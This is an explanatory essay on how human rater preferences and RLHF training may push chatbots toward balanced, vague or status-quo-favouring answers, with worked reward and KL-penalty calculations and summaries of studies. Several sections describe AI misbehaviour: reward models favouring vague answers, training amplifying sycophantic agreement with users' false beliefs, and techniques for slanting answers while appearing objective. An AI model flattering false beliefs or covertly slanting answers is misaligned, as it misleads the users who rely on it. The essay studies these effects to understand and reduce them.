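In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the survey covering the major models released by late summer 2025. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers that readers had judged unslanted much higher in quality than answers that favoured either party. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole do not want chatbots to echo their politics.

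PARETO's participants, by contrast, slightly preferred answers that took their own side. The two surveys' results may differ because Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers were balanced, by giving each side a paragraph, whereas Hall's team relied on readers' judgements. People often think an answer is fair because they agree with it. PARETO's participants rated their own side's answer almost exactly as fair as the balanced one, so some of the answers that Hall's readers called unslanted may have been answers they agreed with.

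### When people want a verdict

Raters don't prefer balance on every question. In *CoVal*, a study for OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries what they wanted from answers to questions involving contested values. Participants ranked four answers to each question, then rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also add their own criteria.

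One question was whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, would help the American economy. On average, participants rated taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively. The researchers summarized the most highly rated criteria as giving thorough pros and cons, so that users can reach their own conclusions, and providing evidence from real trials.

Another question came from a manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. Under the summary, the model should challenge the stereotype and warn about the penalties for discrimination. Some participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection, while others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold the manager. So people can want a polite answer that still takes a side.

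These are two published examples from a set of 986 questions, so they don't show how often people want balance. People also don't always choose the answers that fit their stated criteria. When Hitzig and colleagues used those criteria to predict which of two new answers a person would prefer, their predictions were right a little over 60 per cent of the time.

Too much balance can also embarrass a company. Hall recalls that in 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Gemini's answer left it to each individual to decide, and Google quickly fixed the problem.

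### What companies told paid raters to reward

Paid raters may share these preferences, but they also have instructions to follow. OpenAI published excerpts from the guidelines its contractors used to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless in the final evaluation of InstructGPT in 2022. Harmless answers were kind to people, did not denigrate particular groups, and did not harm "institutions or resources necessary to human wellbeing". A cautious rater might therefore mark down a fierce attack on the courts. In borderline cases, contractors were supposed to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. People expect customer assistants to be polite and keep their politics to themselves, so this test favours inoffensive answers.

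However, the same guidelines discouraged false balance. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model was supposed to correct the premise, not reply that the matter was unclear. The guidelines for producing the training data had different priorities, and ranked helpfulness to the user above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Most of the contractors' comparisons had little to do with political balance, since only about 8 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinions and about 1 per cent for moral judgements.

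OpenAI gave more direct instructions for ChatGPT. Its *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) cites "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance to raters, and says they should not favour any political group. According to Kopytoff's *'I can't answer that'* (2023), the guidelines date from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's launch. They included a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights. The guidelines allowed ChatGPT to present other people's viewpoints on these topics, but not to judge one group as good or bad. They also allowed it to write an argument for using more fossil fuels. If a user asked for arguments in favour of genocide or terrorism, it could only describe those that historical people and movements had made.

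Such rules require balance only on topics that someone considers controversial, and people often don't notice that an arrangement they take for granted is open to dispute. A rater who had never heard anyone question inheritance might see no need for an answer about wills to mention the case against it. The rater could follow the guidelines faithfully and still reward an answer that treated inheritance as a given.

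OpenAI has since published much longer guidance, called the Model Spec. When the company introduced it in 2024, *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* described it as a set of high-level guidelines for human raters. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that a later update encouraged ChatGPT to engage with more controversial topics while staying neutral and offering multiple perspectives.

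The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that the company trains its models to follow the document's principles, though its products do not yet fully do so. The company's stated goals include protecting itself from legal and reputational harm, which is another reason to prefer inoffensive answers. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that ChatGPT should be "objective by default" and help users explore several perspectives on political and cultural disputes.

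One of Anthropic's Constitutional AI prompts refers to a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person. This requires courtesy but not necessarily balance, since such a person might have a firm opinion about inheritance.

These documents show what companies asked for, but not how closely raters followed the instructions or what they would have chosen without them.

### Do reward models prefer vague answers?

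A reward model may favour features that its raters did not. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested this for several features of writing, including vagueness. They call an answer vague if it touches on many aspects of a subject without explaining any. A vague answer to a question about the benefits of exercise might say that exercise supports health and improves wellbeing, while a specific one might explain that exercise reduces fat around the organs, which lowers the risk of diabetes.

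In one study, GPT-4o wrote a vague and a specific answer of roughly the same length to each of 100 questions. Four reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61 per cent of the time, and their rankings differed from those of the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs.

The human judges of vagueness were three of the researchers, and the questions were about research on language processing. Experts reading about their own field probably value detail more than most people do. The reward models were also all trained on the same comparisons, so they may share the quirks of that data.

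But the researchers found similar gaps for other features when ordinary participants from Prolific were the judges. People chose the longer of two answers about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the reward models. They chose answers full of technical jargon 21 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the reward models. So reward models can favour a feature more than people do, even when the people aren't experts.

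Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. When the researchers gave the reward models extra training examples in which the vague answer lost, the models' preference for vagueness fell by about 30 percentage points, with almost no change in their scores on a general test of reward models.

Replacing human raters with language models would not necessarily help. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured vague answers more than the human judges did. Language models are also unreliable judges of political slant, as Hall found that their ratings often differed from those of American readers.

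An answer can be balanced without being vague. A specific, balanced answer on inheritance might say that heirs did not earn the money, but that people save more when they can provide for their families. A vague answer might say only that inheritance raises complex questions about fairness, opportunity and family. Neither gives a verdict, but the specific answer gives readers arguments they could use to criticise or defend inheritance law. Someone who had never questioned inheritance would have no more reason to do so after reading the vague one.

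If reward models also give higher scores to vague answers on political questions, training could produce bland answers even when raters would have preferred clear arguments from both sides. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test political questions, so this is a guess.

### From balance to the status quo

PARETO's survey participants stated their own position just before reading each answer, which may have made them more likely to notice whose side it took. They were free to approve of whatever they liked, whereas OpenAI's paid contractors worked for a client with written guidelines. OpenAI had also selected InstructGPT's contractors partly for how closely their rankings matched those of its researchers. A conservative contractor who preferred the conservative answer would have had good reason to choose the balanced one if the guidelines called for balance.

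Even if paid raters share the public's taste for balance, they may not favour existing arrangements. One of the *CoVal* questions was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where it is established. The most highly rated criteria were that the answer keep a neutral tone, without praise or condemnation, and that it mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Such an answer doesn't condemn the practice, but it gives readers a possible reason to object to it.

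On PARETO's issues, the conservative side does not always defend current law. It wants to keep the Electoral College, the system by which Americans choose their president, but end automatic citizenship for people born in the country. If people approve of balance because it protects existing arrangements, those who want to keep a law should like the balanced answer more than those who want to change it. Stray and colleagues report their results by left and right, which mixes these groups, but other researchers could use the published data to sort participants by whether they support the existing law.

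The same data could also show whether people are more tolerant of arguments for the status quo than of arguments for change. For example, opponents of the Electoral College might rate a defence of it 0.55, while its supporters rate an argument for abolition only 0.40. If this pattern held across many issues, whether the left or the right was defending the existing law, it would suggest that raters favour existing arrangements and not just balance.

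## How does training turn a small rater preference into a strong habit?

If raters pick a balanced answer over a one-sided one 55 times out of 100, standard approval-based training can produce a chatbot that gives balanced answers 88 or even 98 per cent of the time. The increase comes from how developers convert the comparisons into rewards and then train the chatbot on those rewards.

### From comparisons to a reward

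A reward model has to boil thousands of choices down to one score per answer. The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88 per cent. The same equation gives the gap in scores from the share of wins:

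r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters prefer the balanced answer to the one-sided answer in 55 per cent of comparisons. With enough comparisons, a reward model that fits the data well will score the balanced answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

### Why the penalty leaves room for a strong habit

In the last stage of training, the chatbot tries to earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution to this trade-off:

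π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here *x* is the prompt and *y* is an answer. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Dividing by β magnifies the raters' preference because β is small. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the gap of 0.20 becomes 2.0, and exp(2.0) is about 7.4. A model that started by giving balanced and one-sided answers equally often now gives about 7.4 balanced answers for every one-sided answer, so 88 per cent of its answers are balanced. At β = 0.05, the ratio is about 55 to 1, or 98 per cent balanced.

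The table shows how often a model gives the preferred answer after ideal training, if it starts at 50 per cent:

| Raters prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 55% of the time | 55% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% of the time | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' preference. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999 to 0.0001 per cent at β = 0.1.

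The penalty for drifting allows a large drift because it is small compared with the reward. At β = 0.1, raising the share of preferred answers from 50 to 55 per cent adds about 0.010 to the reward, with almost no penalty. The net gain is largest at 88 per cent, where the reward has risen by 0.077 and the penalty is 0.033, leaving 0.044. At 100 per cent, the reward has risen by 0.100 but the penalty is 0.069, so the net gain falls to 0.031.

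Without any penalty, training would keep amplifying the raters' preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of 51 per cent of raters preferring one answer and 49 per cent the other. A model trained only to maximise reward would always give the first. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

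The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gives balanced answers 10 per cent of the time, a 55 per cent preference for them at β = 0.1 raises the rate to 45 per cent. If it starts at 1 per cent, the same preference raises the rate to only 7 per cent. Xiao and colleagues point out that the penalty therefore carries the starting model's biases into the finished one, even if the reward model represents raters perfectly. A chatbot could give balanced answers mainly because its example answers were balanced, with raters adding only a little.

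Training also amplifies preferences that nobody cares much about. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with DPO, which has the same ideal solution, and asked it for short stories about a doctor and a close relative. It often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient. The researchers argue that even if raters have no strong preference between two synonyms, the trained model could use one of them nearly every time.

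### What real training does differently

These calculations assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every answer its own score, and training that runs until it reaches the exact solution. Real training meets none of these conditions, and the differences can make a habit weaker or stronger than calculated.

Developers may stop training before the model reaches that endpoint. Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to have done this, and that stopping early reduces the bias without removing it, because training still moves the model toward the same endpoint.

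The way developers record disagreement among raters can also strengthen a small preference. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many prominent systems take a majority vote among raters and discard the record of how they split. Suppose three raters judge each pair independently, and each has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the balanced answer. The balanced answer then wins the vote 57.5 per cent of the time, which raises the trained model's share of balanced answers at β = 0.1 from 88 to 95 per cent.

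A real reward model also uses the same parameters to score every answer to every prompt, so what it learns about one answer affects its scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a reward model rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. Training looks for the best fit to all the comparisons together, so more frequent patterns can outweigh a unanimous preference. A preference for balance on inheritance could disappear this way, or a preference for balance on abortion could raise the scores of balanced answers about inheritance.

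Raters also make mistakes. In a widely used set of comparisons from Anthropic, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of this to random error. If a 60 per cent preference reflects one clearly better answer and many careless clicks, amplifying it corrects the errors, and amplification does harm only when the minority had a reason for its choice.

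More data would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that raters systematically favour familiar text, and attributes much of the sameness in chatbots' answers to this preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly accurate reward model would preserve it. The preference would also add to the starting model's existing tendency to produce conventional answers. If a conventional answer makes up 60 per cent of the model's responses before training and raters prefer it 55 per cent of the time, its share can rise to 92 per cent. But a preference for familiar wording need not favour existing institutions, since a standard complaint about inherited wealth may be as familiar as a standard defence of it.

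### Two camps and an answer both can accept

The example so far assumes that raters slightly prefer balanced answers. But balanced answers can win even if every rater likes some other answer more.

Suppose half the raters think inheritance is unfair and half think it is fair. They compare a criticism of inheritance, a defence of it and a balanced answer. Each rater values their own side's answer at 2, the balanced answer at 1.6 and the other side's answer at 0. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, so they are less consistent when two answers are close in value.

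Critics value the balanced answer only 0.4 less than the criticism, so they still choose it 40 per cent of the time. Defenders value it 1.6 more than the criticism and choose it 83 per cent of the time. Together, the two camps choose the balanced answer over the criticism in about 62 per cent of comparisons. By symmetry, the balanced answer beats the defence equally often, while the criticism and the defence tie.

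A 62 per cent preference for the balanced answer over either one-sided answer means a reward gap of about 0.475. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of giving the balanced answer rather than either alternative by about 116. Although no rater liked the balanced answer best, a model that started by giving each of the three answers a third of the time now gives it 116/(116 + 1 + 1), or about 98 per cent of the time.

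The balanced answer wins only if each camp values it above the midpoint between the two one-sided answers. Let *m* be its value. It wins more than half its comparisons with the criticism when

P(critics choose it) + P(defenders choose it) > 1

which holds when *m* − 0 is greater than 2 − *m*, and so when *m* is greater than 1. In words, what the other camp gains from balance must exceed what one's own camp gives up. If both camps find the balanced answer evasive and value it at 0.8, it wins only 46 per cent of comparisons, and training at β = 0.1 cuts its share from a third to about 9 per cent. The two one-sided answers then share the rest.

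PARETO's participants rated the balanced answer above this midpoint on average.

The result also depends on the raters being evenly divided. If more than about 77 per cent of them defend inheritance, an answer defending it starts to beat the balanced one. At 90 per cent, the defence wins about 56 per cent of their comparisons, and training turns that small preference into a strong habit of defending inheritance. If the raters were mostly critics, the chatbot would learn to attack inheritance instead.

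This process can amplify a preference for changing the law as well as one for keeping it, because the calculation does not depend on what the law is. It would be the same in a country where the state confiscated large estates. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage. A model trained on those preferences might recommend that change to the law 99 per cent of the time.

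Training would produce a habit of defending the status quo only if some further cause linked the two. For example, raters may be more likely to accept an arrangement they have lived with all their lives, so that most raters in each country defend its law, whatever it is. Or balanced answers may tend to favour existing arrangements. The mathematics of training gives no reason to prefer either idea to its opposite.

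### Averaging over groups the reward model can't see

In the two-camp example, the reward model's training data doesn't show which camp a rater belongs to, only that the balanced answer wins 62 per cent of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". It can include a rater's identity, income or mood, or the instructions they were following.

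Researchers have proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the set. An answer that everyone finds acceptable can therefore beat one that half the raters love and the other half reject.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They gave each option a number from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth that number to everyone, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the options' average value. In this setup, an option worth 0.7 to everyone has a Borda count of about 0.8. An option worth 1.8 to half the population and nothing to the rest has a higher average value, 0.9, but a Borda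 count of about 0.5.

Halpern and colleagues say that the rule favours options that many people find acceptable over options that some people strongly support. They add that critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that it can also fail to choose an option that a majority prefers.

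How well an answer does also depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose raters in the inheritance example always choose the answer they value more. Each one-sided answer then ties with the balanced one, because one camp always votes for it and the other always votes against it. Now add a crude version of the criticism and a crude version of the defence, and suppose each camp likes the balanced answer more than its own side's crude version but less than its polished one. Among the five answers, the balanced one wins 75 per cent of its comparisons and each polished one-sided answer wins 62.5 per cent, although no rater has changed their mind about the original three.

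These other answers usually come from the chatbot itself. Halpern and colleagues note that language models tend to write many near-copies of a few answers, and that adding near-copies can change the rewards that other answers receive. So a reward model may score balanced answers higher partly because of which one-sided answers the chatbot happened to write.

The Borda count can also give too little weight to people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have wealthy parents and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Their mild preference outweighs the strong interest of the students who need the grant, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often.

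This example is closer to system justification than a balanced answer on inheritance is. A chatbot that stopped mentioning grants, unions or rent tribunals because most raters found them irrelevant would tell poorer users about fewer ways to improve their position. It would make the system look harder to change, even if it never called the system fair. But the example is hypothetical, and leaving out what most raters find irrelevant would also suppress information about defending one's position if only a few raters needed it.

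Collecting comparisons in the usual way can't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average value. If each rater makes only one comparison, a group of indifferent raters and a group split evenly between two strong preferences both produce a 50–50 result, so the data can't distinguish them. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can reveal the difference under certain conditions, and that the time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

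Changing the voting rule might not help either. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces the single score with head-to-head comparisons. It trains a model to give answers that would win at least half of their comparisons against any rival model's. If one answer beats every other, a model trained this way without a penalty gives that answer every time. In the two-camp example, the share of balanced answers would rise from 98 to 100 per cent.

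Changing the penalty can stop the amplification itself. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its starting point and another that rewards variety. Xiao and colleagues changed it so that the model would give each answer in proportion to the reward model's preference for it. For the two camps, their method would give the balanced answer about 45 per cent of the time. In tests on two small models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch between the models' answers and the raters' preferences by 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B. Slocum and colleagues found that making answers fully proportional with their own method made the writing worse, and that a middle setting worked best.

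### When does training increase a particular behaviour?

A real chatbot can write millions of different answers, and raters may like or dislike them for many reasons. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training will make a particular behaviour more common across all these answers. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any measurable feature of an answer.

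Let *g* be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Under ideal training,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers. Covariance is positive when two things tend to rise together. So a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it tend to have higher values of exp(r/β), the factor by which training multiplies their probability.

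For the 55 per cent preference at β = 0.1, the covariance is 0.25 × (7.4 − 1), or about 1.6, and the average factor is 4.2. Dividing the covariance by the average factor gives 0.38, the rise from 50 to 88 per cent. The 0.25 is the share of answers with the feature multiplied by the share without it. If the starting model always or never shows the feature, this product is zero and training cannot change how often the feature appears.

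When the penalty is strong (large β), the behaviour grows if answers that show it receive higher rewards on average. Under weaker penalties, a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the outcome. Suppose every criticism of inheritance scores 0.1, while nine out of ten defences score 0 and one in ten is so well written that it scores 0.5. Criticism has the higher average, 0.1 against 0.05, but at β = 0.1 defence grows from half of all answers to 85 per cent, because the excellent defences gain a factor of 148.

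Shapira and colleagues traced the reward gap back to the raters. The gap favours agreement if raters prefer agreeing answers to correcting ones on average, across all such pairs. The average is taken on the log-odds scale, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. This scale gives extra weight to lopsided results, so a few heavy losses for agreeing answers can outweigh many narrow wins.

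They then tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Next, they drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest score. Despite the possible exceptions, the average gap predicted how drawing more answers would change the chatbot's behaviour. It agreed more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

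Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers and *m*₀ is the average for the rest. If *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀, no penalty is needed. In the example of the excellent defences, a penalty of about 0.18 on every defence would bring defence back to half of all answers. Shapira and colleagues proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing the increase. They did not train a chatbot with it. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and they warn that neutrality can be hard to tell from mild endorsement.

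### The condition for system-justifying answers

The same equation can make the claim about the status quo precise. Suppose judges mark whether each answer presents private inheritance as fair. A positive covariance between this mark and the reward factor means that training will make the chatbot defend inheritance more. But for its answers to become more system-justifying, the increase must be larger in a society where private inheritance is the law than in one where it isn't:

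change where it is the law − change where it is not > 0

Suppose the starting model presents inheritance as fair half the time in both societies. If raters prefer that answer 55 per cent of the time in both, training at β = 0.1 raises its share to 88 per cent in each, leaving no difference between them. If raters prefer it 55 per cent of the time where inheritance is the law and are indifferent where it isn't, the chatbot presents inheritance as fair 88 per cent of the time in the first society and 50 per cent in the second, so a five-point difference in the raters' choices becomes a 38-point difference in the chatbot's answers.

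A very small status quo bias among raters could therefore produce a large one in a chatbot, and a study with a few hundred comparisons might not detect the raters' bias. For example, if raters chose the favourable answer 52 per cent of the time in one society and 50 per cent in the other, the chatbot would give that answer 69 per cent of the time in the first society and 50 per cent in the second.

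A general preference for balance can instead reduce system justification by this measure. If the starting model usually defends inheritance where it is the law and criticises it where it isn't, training it to give the same balanced answer in both societies shrinks the difference. Balance could increase system justification by this measure only if the chatbot gave balanced answers in one society but not the other.

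Adapting Shapira and colleagues' penalty would be difficult, because penalising every answer that defends current law would also punish good defences of good laws and could make the chatbot habitually critical. Developers would have to penalise only the difference between its answers about the two societies. Even then, the method would stop training from adding to a bias but would not remove any bias already in the starting model.

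### An experiment with mixed opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training amplifies an imbalance of opinions. They took multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and kept those on which the most common answer differed between two groups defined by party, education or religion. The party comparison alone had 200 questions. For each pair of groups, the researchers built 11 sets of training data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10 percentage points.

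They used these data to train three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with training the model to imitate example answers. One ended there, and the other four added DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several answers to a question, and training then makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

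When 70 per cent of the training answers were Democratic, a model amplified the imbalance if it sided with Democrats more than 70 per cent of the time, counting only answers that matched one party or the other. On questions whose meaning the training data had covered, all five paths amplified the imbalance for every model and every pair of groups. The result held when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the options instead of only the model's top choice, and when they mixed in general training data.

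| Training path | Amplification on covered questions | Undoing an existing lean with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | Strong | Works with a roughly balanced set of examples |
| Examples, then DPO | Strong | An extreme lean needs a clear majority of opposing answers |
| Examples, then GRPO | Weaker | Similar to DPO, except for the most extreme leans |
| Examples, DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Keeps the most of the original lean |
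| Examples, GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Harder than with DPO or GRPO alone |

Training on example answers strongly amplified the imbalance, even without any comparisons between answers. So the reward formula can't be the only cause of amplification, and example answers alone might create a strong habit of balance. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that this kind of training can leave a model's answers either less or more varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

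When Liu and colleagues had the models reason before answering, amplification was much weaker. A model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers learned the lean without exaggerating it, siding with Democrats about 70 per cent of the time. Many current chatbots reason before answering, so the largest effects in the formulas may overstate how much these chatbots amplify a lean.

The lean also spread, less strongly, to questions that the training data hadn't covered. There it followed the mixture most clearly between 30 and 70 per cent, then levelled off, and stayed smaller than the imbalance in the data. Rater preferences may therefore have less effect on subjects that companies don't treat as controversial. If raters see many questions about abortion and few about inheritance, their preferences may strongly affect answers about abortion but only modestly affect answers about inheritance.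 A habit of writing in a balanced style might spread more easily than an opinion does, but the experiment used multiple-choice questions and could not test this.

To test whether a lean could be undone, the researchers trained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. A second round of roughly balanced examples brought every version back to an even split, but DPO on balanced data left most of the original lean in place. When the training included GRPO, no mixture of opinions could bring some versions back to an even split.

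A model's training history still mattered when its answers looked the same as another model's. The researchers told models to ignore earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. In two-stage training, this instruction flipped 58 per cent of the relevant answers from models that had been neutral throughout, but 2 per cent from models that had leaned Republican throughout and 14 per cent from those that had leaned Democratic.

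Political leanings also passed from one model to another. Smaller models trained on a leaning model's answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions picked up some of its politics, even though the questions didn't call for opinions. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so the preferences of one company's raters could influence chatbots they never rated.

The experiment supports the idea that training turns a modest imbalance into a stronger habit, at least on familiar questions. But the researchers chose the mixtures themselves and used each group's most common survey answer, so the experiment did not involve rater approval. They also could not measure how far the models had moved from their original opinions, because the untrained base models picked the first option on at least 95 per cent of the questions, regardless of its content. Since neither party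 always defends current law, a model that amplifies either party's views does not necessarily defend the status quo.

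## When does a balanced answer defend existing arrangements?

Training can make a chatbot give balanced answers almost every time. These answers give no verdict, so they don't seem to defend anything. Anyone who thinks they protect the status quo has to explain how, and there are at least four possible explanations.

### How balance could favour what exists

The simplest is that a law stays in force until somebody changes it. Suppose a voter asks whether to support a higher inheritance tax:

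> There are serious arguments on both sides. Whether you support the change depends on how you weigh opportunity against family.

A reader who is still undecided after reading a balanced answer about a tax will probably not campaign to change it. This helps keep the tax in place only if it continues unless someone acts. If the tax were due to expire at the end of the year, the same answer would help the people who want it gone. Even when the answer helps the tax survive, it doesn't justify the tax, because it doesn't call it fair.

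Balance does more for the status quo when current opinion decides which positions count as reasonable:

> Reasonable people disagree about the right rate. Some would keep it at 20 per cent, while others would raise it to 30.

This answer leaves out people who want to abolish inheritance. In a country where the state takes large estates, the same model might write that some people would let heirs keep a tenth and others a fifth, and never mention letting them keep everything. Both answers are balanced, but each includes only variations on the local system. Because the list of options changes with the law, these answers fit the definition of a system-justifying output. In Britain in 1780, a balanced answer about who should vote would probably have discussed how much property a man needed, without mentioning votes for women.

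Researchers who want chatbots to cover more views face this problem too. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. An unpopular view can still qualify on the evidence, but popularity is easier to measure, and people's views partly reflect the laws they grew up with. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that any list of reasonable views depends on who proposed them and who judged them defensible.

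A third possibility is that the chatbot demands proof from people who want change but not from people who don't:

> Supporters say a higher tax would widen opportunity, but the evidence is mixed and the effects are hard to predict. The current system lets parents provide for their children.

Here all the doubts concern the proposal, while the benefit of the present system is stated as fact. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, call this asymmetric skepticism, one of 38 techniques they list that let a model slant an answer while seeming objective. Another is "weaponized nuance", calling a question complex only when the clear conclusion would be unwelcome. They are concerned with slant towards the left or the right, but the same techniques could favour existing laws whichever side supports them. The extra doubt is sometimes fair, because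 an existing tax has a record to examine and a proposed one has only forecasts.

Finally, a chatbot might leave out causes that sound political. Suppose a user asks why so many people in town are in debt:

> People often fall into debt after losing a job, overspending or failing to budget. A written spending plan can help.

Few readers would object to the answer, but it doesn't mention low wages, high rents or the rules on lending, so debt looks like a matter of personal habits. Phan and colleagues note that telling a story through individual cases tends to direct blame at individuals, while a systemic account directs attention to institutions. They treat either approach as biased if a model uses it for only one side. By that standard, a chatbot would favour the status quo if it attributed debt at home to people's spending and debt abroad to bad institutions. But a user who only wants help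 with a budget doesn't need a discussion of wages.

### Fine-tuning as a way of ordering society

Zajko makes the broadest argument of this kind, describing fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, as a process of "social ordering". A base model picks up social hierarchies from its training text. It may, for example, make the doctor in a story a man and the nurse a woman. Companies pay workers to give some of this language low ratings. Users then find ways around the restrictions and the companies adjust the model again, so the companies keep deciding which social distinctions their chatbots will repeat.

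Training doesn't always reproduce the existing order. Zajko describes an early version of GPT-4 that answered the question "Who are the people getting married?" with scenarios about a Lisa and a Mark. After more training, the version OpenAI released asked for more context. This later answer doesn't assume that the couple is a man and a woman, even though the law in some countries requires it.

Zajko objects that the companies stop at equal treatment. The form InstructGPT's contractors filled in covered ten protected classes, such as race, sex, age and disability. Such training discourages answers claiming that women make worse leaders than men, but does little to encourage discussion of why men hold most senior jobs. Zajko compares this to liberal feminism, as opposed to radical and intersectional forms that try to expose and oppose systems of domination. An answer that condemns prejudice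 could therefore make a hierarchy look fairer than it is by implying that prejudiced individuals are the whole problem.

The evidence for this is mostly companies' own documents, along with some prompting by Zajko, who calls it an "algorithmic poke" at best, not an audit. The documents show which kinds of language the companies wanted to discourage, but they don't show that training removed criticism of institutions. The base model may have offered little such criticism to begin with.

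### The case for neutrality

Stray and colleagues defend neutrality on moral as well as practical grounds. They cite the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". They also cite John Rawls, who proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. People who didn't know which side of the inheritance debate they would be on couldn't tailor a chatbot to suit themselves, so they might well choose one that treated both sides alike.

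Stray and colleagues take their practical argument from conflict mediation, where neutrality helps a mediator keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by one camp. They accept that there are good arguments for AI built for activism, and claim only that the public needs some models that are widely used and broadly trusted.

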